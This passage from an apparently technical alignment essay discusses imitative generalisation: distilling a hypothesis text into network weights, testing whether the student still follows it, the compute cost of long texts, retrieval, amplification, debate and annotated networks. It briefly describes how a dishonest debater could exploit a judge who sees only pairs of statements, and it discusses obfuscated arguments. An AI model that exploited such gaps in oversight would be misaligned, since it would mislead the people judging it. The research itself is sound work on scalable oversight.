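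The compute used to train the hypernetwork also counts. CLIK took 39,100 processor-hours for a model with only 4 billion weights, although CLIK-B took 10,300. *Internalizer* (2026) lists further limits of Doc-to-LoRA: it has only worked on models with 2 to 7 billion weights, its training data consists of questions about documents, and each new base model needs a new hypernetwork. The last limit is awkward for imitative generalisation because the learned likelihood model f keeps changing as people supply new answers. A hypernetwork trained for an earlier version of f might still work for the current one, but someone would have to test it.

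Accuracy is the bigger problem for now. A search has to measure how a small edit to a hypothesis changes the predictions, and if the adapter doesn't capture the edit, both versions get the same score. It would be more reasonable to use a hypernetwork to reject poor candidates early, then read the remaining texts from a cache.

### Where the student can depart from the text

A student learns to match its teacher only on questions like those in its training. Suppose Z is the wolf rule and the training questions are the photographs in D, where every husky stands on snow. The teacher follows the wolf rule, but the student could give the same answers by looking for snow. The weights would then contain a different rule from the one people approved. Since distillation doesn't need correct labels, the obvious remedy is to add photographs from D*, where some of the huskies stand on grass, to the training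 questions.

Snell and colleagues found a mistake of this kind. They numbered four tasks and trained a student to do the right task from only the number and an input. They then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When each task had its own kind of input during training, the student could ignore the number and recognise the task from its input. Its accuracy was 68% with the correct number and 61% with a wrong one. When they mixed all the kinds of input during training, its accuracy was 70% with the correct number and 16% with a wrong one.

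Putting a text into weights can also make a model worse at answering questions unrelated to the text. Zheng and colleagues tested their larger model on common-sense questions with a story's adapter active, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 72%. They recovered about half of the loss by switching the adapter off whenever the adapted model was too uncertain about the first token of its answer. Charakorn and colleagues compiled the single sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then tested the model on SQuAD questions. It scored 0.10, compared with 0.20 when the same sentence was in its prompt. They suspect that training had built into the hypernetwork an assumption that every question would be about the compiled text, and suggest adding unrelated questions to its training.

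The model's prior knowledge can also override the text. Zhong and colleagues tested this by changing facts, such as the location of a famous landmark. They also wrote passages about invented people and things, and pairs of passages that differed in a single made-up fact. The table gives percentages of answers, except in the second row, which gives percentages of pairs.

| Result | Text in the prompt | CLIK | Doc-to-LoRA, retrained |
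|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about invented things | 91 | 67 | 45 |
| Correct for both passages in a pair | 89 | 56 | 23 |
| Follows the text against a well-known fact | 85 | 56 | 38 |
| Gives the well-known fact instead | 12 | 32 | 55 |

This is worrying for a hypothesis chosen because it predicts data better than existing beliefs do. The parts of Z that contradict what the model has already learned may be the most valuable, and they seem to be among the most likely to be lost.

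### Editing the text afterwards

If someone corrects a sentence in a prompt, the correction affects the next answer. Once Z is in the weights, correcting its text has no effect until someone distils the new version. If they forget, people reading Z will misunderstand what the model is doing. Okoshi and colleagues give the difficulty of updating weights as one reason to store a text's effects in a lookup table instead, since the table can take in new text without training.

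Updating the existing student would take less work than starting again, but it can lower scores sharply. Zheng and colleagues tested a method that distils one text after another into the same adapter. With their smaller model, it scored 26.5 on questions about the latest story, but 6.6 on questions about that story once the next one had been added. When Zhong and colleagues gave CLIK an existing adapter and some new text, without training it for this, the SQuAD score fell from 46.3 to 25.2. Starting again from the original model is safer, but then a one-word edit takes as much computation as a new text.

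With a hypernetwork, people can treat the text as the master copy. *vSFT* (2026) describes this as an advantage, because people can store and edit adapters as natural language and convert them to weights only when needed. *Doc-to-Atom* (2026) compiles a document into small separate units and assembles the relevant ones for each question. An edit might then affect only one unit, although changing a definition could still alter the meaning of many others.

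### Checking that the student still follows Z

People can check a student by drawing questions at random, having a careful reader answer them with Z, and comparing those answers with the student's. They need to use questions that the student didn't train on and decide beforehand what counts as a disagreement, such as a difference of more than 0.1 in the probability of any label.

Suppose the student disagrees with the reader on a share p of all such questions. The probability of finding no disagreement among n random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that still has a 5% chance of passing:

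p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 questions produce no disagreement, people can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 questions with no disagreement. If they find one disagreement, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of questions. When a check fails and the developer retrains the student, the next check needs new questions. Otherwise, the developer could keep retraining until a student happened to pass.

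A language model with Z in its prompt can act as the reader, and 3,000 cached evaluations take about 15% as much computation as distilling the text from 10,000 questions. But this only tests whether the student matches the teacher, and both may misunderstand Z in the same way. A human reader also tests whether the teacher understood Z. At five minutes per question, plus about five hours to read Z, 300 questions would take about 30 hours and 3,000 would take about 255.

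The bound holds only for questions from the same source as the sample. A student tested on photographs from D could pass perfectly and still fail on every husky in D* that stands on grass. As with errors in f, a random sample will also usually miss a rare failure, such as ignoring a paragraph of Z that matters for one question in 10,000.

More deliberate tests can find such failures. Someone can write questions that depend on each paragraph of Z in turn. They can also change one paragraph, compile both versions, and check whether the right answers change and the others stay the same, as Zhong and colleagues did with their pairs of passages. These tests show which parts of the text reached the weights, but they don't bound the overall rate of disagreement.

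### The last step of imitative generalisation

The last step of imitative generalisation moves Z* into weights by training the final network to imitate people's answers. This is context distillation with human teachers, who are much slower than a model.

Using f as the teacher would save this labour, because f already imitates people who are using Z, but the final network would copy any errors f makes on D*. f learned from human answers to questions in D, so its imitation may break down on the new questions in D*. Human answers to a sample of D* avoid this problem, because people apply Z* to the new questions themselves.

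## Does the cost force a competitive hypothesis to become weights?

Distillation puts a finished text into a network. Some researchers suspect that a hypothesis good enough to compete with ordinary training would have to resemble a network's weights from the start. One argument for this begins with the cost of using text and has four premises:

1. To compete with a network trained on D, Z has to contain what that network learned from D.
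2. Written out as text, this would be extremely long, perhaps longer than the network itself.
3. Every likelihood evaluation has to use Z.
4. The competing network needs only one forward pass per example.

If all of these are true, a text that is competitive with the network takes far more computation to use, and only a Z in the form of weights avoids the extra computation.

### How Christiano and Irving reached this view

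In *Learning the prior* (July 2020), Christiano imagined that Z could be trillions of words long, and thought that complex beliefs might need a text many orders of magnitude larger than the network f. About a year later, he argued in the comments that Z only has to compete with a trained network's weights, which are already a compressed version of D. He therefore now expected Z to be about as large as the network's parameters, and wrote that it "has to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network".

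Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate together with Christiano and Dario Amodei, came to a similar conclusion in April 2022. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes his remark that Z being weights "is a likely endpoint".

Christiano worried that nobody knows what an object like Z, which could be as large as the weights, would look like if a person also had to reason with it. He was considering a person with plenty of time to study Z, and he expected the extension to people with less time to be straightforward. His worry therefore doesn't depend on how much reading Z requires, and he could be right even if the argument based on that fails.

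### How long a competitive text would be

The network in the worked case has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 1.1 trillion bits. At roughly one bit per letter and five letters per word, that is equivalent to about 220 billion words of English text. The weights probably hold much less usable knowledge than this. If each held one bit, the text would have 14 billion words, which would take a person about 490 years to read full-time. A model with this shorter text in a prefix cache would need about 350,000 times as many operations per example as the competing network.

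But that text would include everything the network knows, such as English grammar and what a wolf looks like. Z can leave out whatever its reader already knows. Some knowledge can also be stated briefly. One commenter on *Learning the prior* suggested that if D recorded the movements of the planets, Z could be the laws of physics.

Z matters most when a model knows things people don't, because those are the models Barnes wants to supervise. The reader's knowledge helps least in that case, since anything the network has discovered and people haven't would have to be in the text.

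The length of a useful Z is also limited, because AI systems that can look things up in a huge Z could look them up in D instead. The commenter who raised this with Christiano thought Z would be better if it was much smaller than D, and described this as "amortizing the cost of distilling D". If D is a billion examples of 500 tokens each, it is 500 billion tokens long. The 14-billion-word text would be about 1/27 as long as D, but the 220-billion-word text would be more than half as long.

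A Z that contains less than the network might still be enough to make the network safe. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving described two ways this could happen. The part people can't read might be small enough for ordinary safety margins to cover, or researchers might find a way to make a model act only on knowledge that people can read. The second option would lower the network's performance somewhat, so it wouldn't satisfy a developer who wanted all of it.

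### Finding the relevant pages

Every evaluation has to use Z, but it doesn't have to use all of Z. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out, someone labelling a photograph of a dog only needs the descriptions of dogs that look similar.

Retrieval is the simplest way to find the passages of Z relevant to x. A program splits Z into passages, uses embedding (the method used to compare neuron explanations with text) to find the ten closest to x, and puts only those in the prompt with x. The comparison takes almost no computation. If x and each passage are 500 tokens long, the reader processes 5,500 tokens instead of the 500 in x alone. That takes about 12 times as many operations, however long Z is.

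Amplification means splitting a question among copies of a model. A copy asked what Z implies about an election might ask a second copy what Z contains about wages and a third what it contains about wars. Those copies can split their own questions further. If Z has contents pages arranged in a tree, a copy can pick one entry on each page until it reaches the right passage. With ten entries per page, a text ten times as long needs only one more step. If nobody can tell in advance which parts matter, a separate copy can read each chunk of Z.

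The table applies the earlier formula to these methods. Each entry is the method's number of operations per example relative to the competing network's. Contents pages are 1,000 tokens, and chunks are 5,000 tokens and already cached. The entries exclude the short answers that the copies write, which would add a little.

| How the reader uses Z | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
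|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in a prefix cache | 2.9 | 20 | 1,900 |
| Retrieval of ten passages | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Contents pages, leading to one passage | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| A separate copy for each chunk | 22 | 220 | 22,000 |

For a text the length of a short novel, caching the whole text takes the least computation. Retrieval takes less than caching only above about 560,000 tokens. Giving each chunk to a separate copy takes the most computation, because every copy has to process x again.

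Splitting the work can save more when the model writes out a lot of reasoning. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) explains that in a recursive system, each new token only has to attend to the active part of the work. If 5,000 of 100,000 tokens are active, attention takes a twentieth of the operations. In the worked case, this would reduce the total operations per token by a factor of only 2.6, because the model still has to apply its weights. The paper also suggests using smaller models for routine parts, which could save more.

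With any of these methods, a person can read the selected passages and the copies' answers. But the reader now predicts from only those passages, so a good text can score badly if the program selects the wrong ones. Suppose page 3 states that governments lose votes when wages fall, and page 200 makes an exception for governments that have just taken office. A search for "wages" would find the rule and could easily miss the exception.

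### When most of the text matters

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested something close to amplification on long texts. Their system stores the text as a variable in a Python program. The main model starts with only a few facts about the text, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces, and calls a model on any number of the pieces. The code stores the results in further variables, and the main model receives only a short extract of anything the code prints, so its context doesn't fill up.

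They chose tasks that differ in how much of the text matters:

- BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers need facts from several documents out of 1,000. The number of relevant documents stays roughly constant however many others there are.
- OOLONG asks questions that depend on nearly every line of a text, such as counts of different kinds of entry. The work grows in proportion to the length.
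- OOLONG-Pairs asks questions about nearly every pair of entries, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work.

The table shows scores out of 100 and the average price per question. GPT-5 was the main model, and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the questions about pieces. The search agent could run code and look up passages with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query.

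| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading directly | 0 (text too long) | 44.0 (14¢) | 0.1 (16¢) |
| Search agent | 51.0 (71¢) | 38.0 (61¢) | 24.7 (75¢) |
| Recursive, one level | 91.3 (99¢) | 56.0 (43¢) | 58.0 (33¢) |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 92.0 (51¢) | 58.0 (51¢) | 76.0 (39¢) |

Search did worse than reading directly on OOLONG, where there were hardly any irrelevant lines to skip. The recursive system did better on all three tasks, but scored only 58 on OOLONG. Prices varied a lot between questions, and OOLONG-Pairs had only 20 questions, so small differences are unreliable. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models may be better at reading long texts directly.

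A hypothesis could be like any of these tasks. A guide to dog breeds is like BrowseComp-Plus, since most of it is irrelevant to a given dog. A theory of elections with a thousand rules that each shift the probability slightly is more like OOLONG. If any rule can change the effect of any other, there are about 500,000 pairs to consider for each election.

These prices are fine for a single question but high for a search. At 43 cents per evaluation, scoring 1,000 candidates on 10,000 examples each would cost $4.3 million. Using smaller models as readers could lower this cost. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 examples of recursive reading from unrelated subjects, and its scores rose by a median of 28%.

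### Debate over what the text implies

In retrieval and amplification, nobody checks whether the selected passages give a fair picture of Z. Debate adds an opponent, and each side quotes passages from Z to the human judge. If one side quotes the rule about falling wages, the other can quote the exception for new governments. The judge reads a few sentences instead of all of Z. Christiano suggested using debate this way for a Z as large as a library.

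This can work even when every part of Z matters, at least in an idealised setting, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They count the bits a judge has to read to decide a yes/no question about an input of n bits. For any question that debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only on the order of log n bits.

A simple case is whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of ones. The answer depends on every bit. The debate goes like this:

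1. Alice goes through the string and writes down, after each bit, whether the count so far is odd or even.
2. Bob accepts her answer or points to one step where she made a mistake. Naming one of a million positions takes about 20 bits.
3. The judge reads those 20 bits, then checks the step using three more: Alice's previous value, the next bit of the string, and her new value.

Bob has no wrong step to point to if Alice is right, but if her final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest Bob can find it. A computation with a trillion steps would need only about 43 bits. Similarly, Alice could write down a running total of the effects of a thousand rules on an election forecast, and the judge would check a single addition.

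This saves the judge's time but not the debaters' computation, since Alice has to write out every step for every x. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives bounds for computations that rely on human judgements. Let T be the number of steps and K a measure of how strongly the result responds to small changes in those judgements. Up to constant factors, each debater has to sample K² log T judgements for each of the T steps, while the judge has to supply only K² in total, however many steps there are.

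The result in *Debate is efficient with your time* also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a known procedure exactly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list tests with real language models as an open problem. When debaters have limited computing power, an argument can have so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it seems to be part of why Christiano became less keen on very large texts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol for this problem that also splits a computation into steps and requires few human judgements.

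A commenter asked Barnes whether Z only makes methods such as debate more efficient. She replied that without Z, a debate could answer the same questions only by including subtrees as large as the whole training dataset at arbitrary points, which she thought "counts as a ridiculous amount of compute". One pass over a billion examples would take the model in the worked case about 7 × 10²² operations, 350 million times as many as one evaluation with a cached Z of 100,000 tokens.

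### The prior covers the whole text

Selective reading works for the likelihood because each x may need only a few pages of Z. Prior(Z) is difficult to judge from excerpts because it is the probability that all of Z is true, but the search evaluates it only once per candidate, so it takes little compute.

If Z consists of 1,000 independent statements and each is 99.9% certain, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. A million such statements would lower the log prior by about 1,000 nats. Over a billion examples, a text could make up that loss by improving the prediction of each example by a millionth of a nat.

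The statements in a real text aren't independent, and looking at a few at a time doesn't show how likely they are to all be true together. An example adapted from *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses three statements about the roll of a four-sided die: "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 1 or 4". Any two are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true together with the same probability. If the last statement is changed to "the result is 2 or 3", any two are still both true with probability 1/4, but all three can't be true together. A judge who saw only pairs couldn't tell these cases apart, and a dishonest debater could exploit that.

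Dividing Z into unrelated chapters might not help either. Irving imagined a series of statements that starts with huskies looking like wolves and changes slightly at each step until it reaches "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Each statement is closely related to many of its neighbours, so there is no obvious place to draw a boundary.

It helps that people only have to compare two versions of Z, which is much easier if the change affects few other statements. But Barnes wasn't sure how serious the remaining difficulty would be.

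### What the competing network pays

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, so the premise that the competing network needs only one forward pass is often false. If both sides reason this way, the compute gap in the worked case is only a factor of about 2.8. Imitative generalisation also ends with a network that doesn't read Z, so the text adds no compute when people use the finished system. The extra work is in the search and in collecting the human answers.

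The compute required rules out reading billions of words for every example, but it doesn't force anyone to give up on text where a few passages are enough. In that case retrieval keeps the gap at around 12, which is still a lot of extra compute. The gap could be enormous if most of a very long Z matters to every x. Christiano's reason seems stronger to me than the compute argument, because selective reading doesn't help with knowledge that nobody can put into words.

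### A text that a model writes on demand

Christiano originally proposed to avoid the problem of length by never writing Z down in full. A model, M_z, would produce any part of it on request, such as its *i*th word. He doubted that this would work for one long stretch of prose and preferred a tree, in which M_z explains a complicated idea in terms of slightly simpler ones, and those in terms of simpler ones still, until a person can read the result directly. M_z then only has to explain one step at a time.

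The imagined text needs little storage, because M_z takes up the same space however long the text is, but each page still takes computation. If M_z is as large as the model in the worked case, writing a page of 1,000 tokens and having the reader use it takes about five times as many operations as running the competing network. Following six pages down a tree takes about 30 times as many, unless a program has stored the pages from an earlier request.

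People can read any page they ask for, but never the whole text. Some pages might come up only for questions in D*, so the search would never have tested them on D. Christiano answered that the system judging the prior can look at every page. Training would reward it for pointing out pages that D never needed, since they make Z unnecessarily complex. His answer requires the system to judge an enormous text as a whole, which is the same difficulty as with the prior.

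### Searching over numbers instead of texts

The search also can't afford to give f all the weights of M_z as input. Christiano therefore proposed a short list of numbers, z, that determines which text M_z writes:

1. Train M_z to imitate how people, with help from AI systems, come up with hypotheses. Different values of z give different texts.
2. Train f and the model of the prior to take z as input in place of the text. Whenever their training needs to refer to the text, M_z writes the relevant part.
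3. Adjust z to maximise the same score as before, with z in place of Z.

Each evaluation therefore takes very little computation. If z takes up as much room as 100 tokens, f needs about 1.2 times as many operations as the competing network. The search can also use gradients, unlike a search over text. Christiano hoped that learning to imitate people's exploration would be fairly easy, and that searching among the results would be easier than searching among neural networks.

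But a short list can't hold much information. A thousand 16-bit numbers contain 16,000 bits, about as many as 3,200 words of English. If the chosen text is much longer than that, most of its content must already be in the weights of M_z, and z only selects it. In that case, z couldn't add discoveries from D that M_z couldn't already express.

People can't read the winning z itself, but they can still read the text that M_z writes from it. However, f's predictions may not match what a careful reader would conclude from that text. Gradient search would be especially good at finding values of z where f makes useful mistakes, so people would have to check f's predictions for the winning z against the text.

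### A network with notes

In the remaining option, the annotated network that Barnes suggested, Z is still mostly weights. Developers could start with a network trained on D, which already contains useful features such as detectors for ears and tails. They would then adjust the weights and the annotations together to make the combination plausible to people and useful for predicting D.

Running the network takes one forward pass, the same as for its competitor. The reader needs only the notes on parts that are active for the current x. Suppose a network has 458,752 neurons, like the one Transluce described, with a 30-token note for each. The notes would total about 10 million words, or roughly 720 hours of reading. If 100 notes are relevant to an example, they add 3,000 tokens, and the whole evaluation takes about eight times as many operations as running the network alone.

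The main problem is then whether the notes are right. Most of GPT-4's explanations of single neurons were poor, and even accurate explanations may not show how thousands of neurons work together. Barnes says it isn't clear what kind of notes would let a person use everything a network has learned, or judge whether its calculations are plausible.

This brings imitative generalisation close to microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In microscope AI, researchers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without deploying the network. Barnes mentions that a team at OpenAI learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by exploring pictures of what a vision network's neurons respond to. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if Z has to be weights, imitative generalisation may reduce to a version of microscope AI.

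Learned knowledge could also be split between text and weights. For cases where a readable prompt performs worse than reinforcement learning, one commenter on *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* proposed distilling the difference between the prompted model and the trained one into a small adapter, then using interpretability tools to work out what it does. An optimiser could add the findings to the prompt and repeat the process. The prompt would gradually come to include whatever people can put into words, and the adapter would show how much is left.
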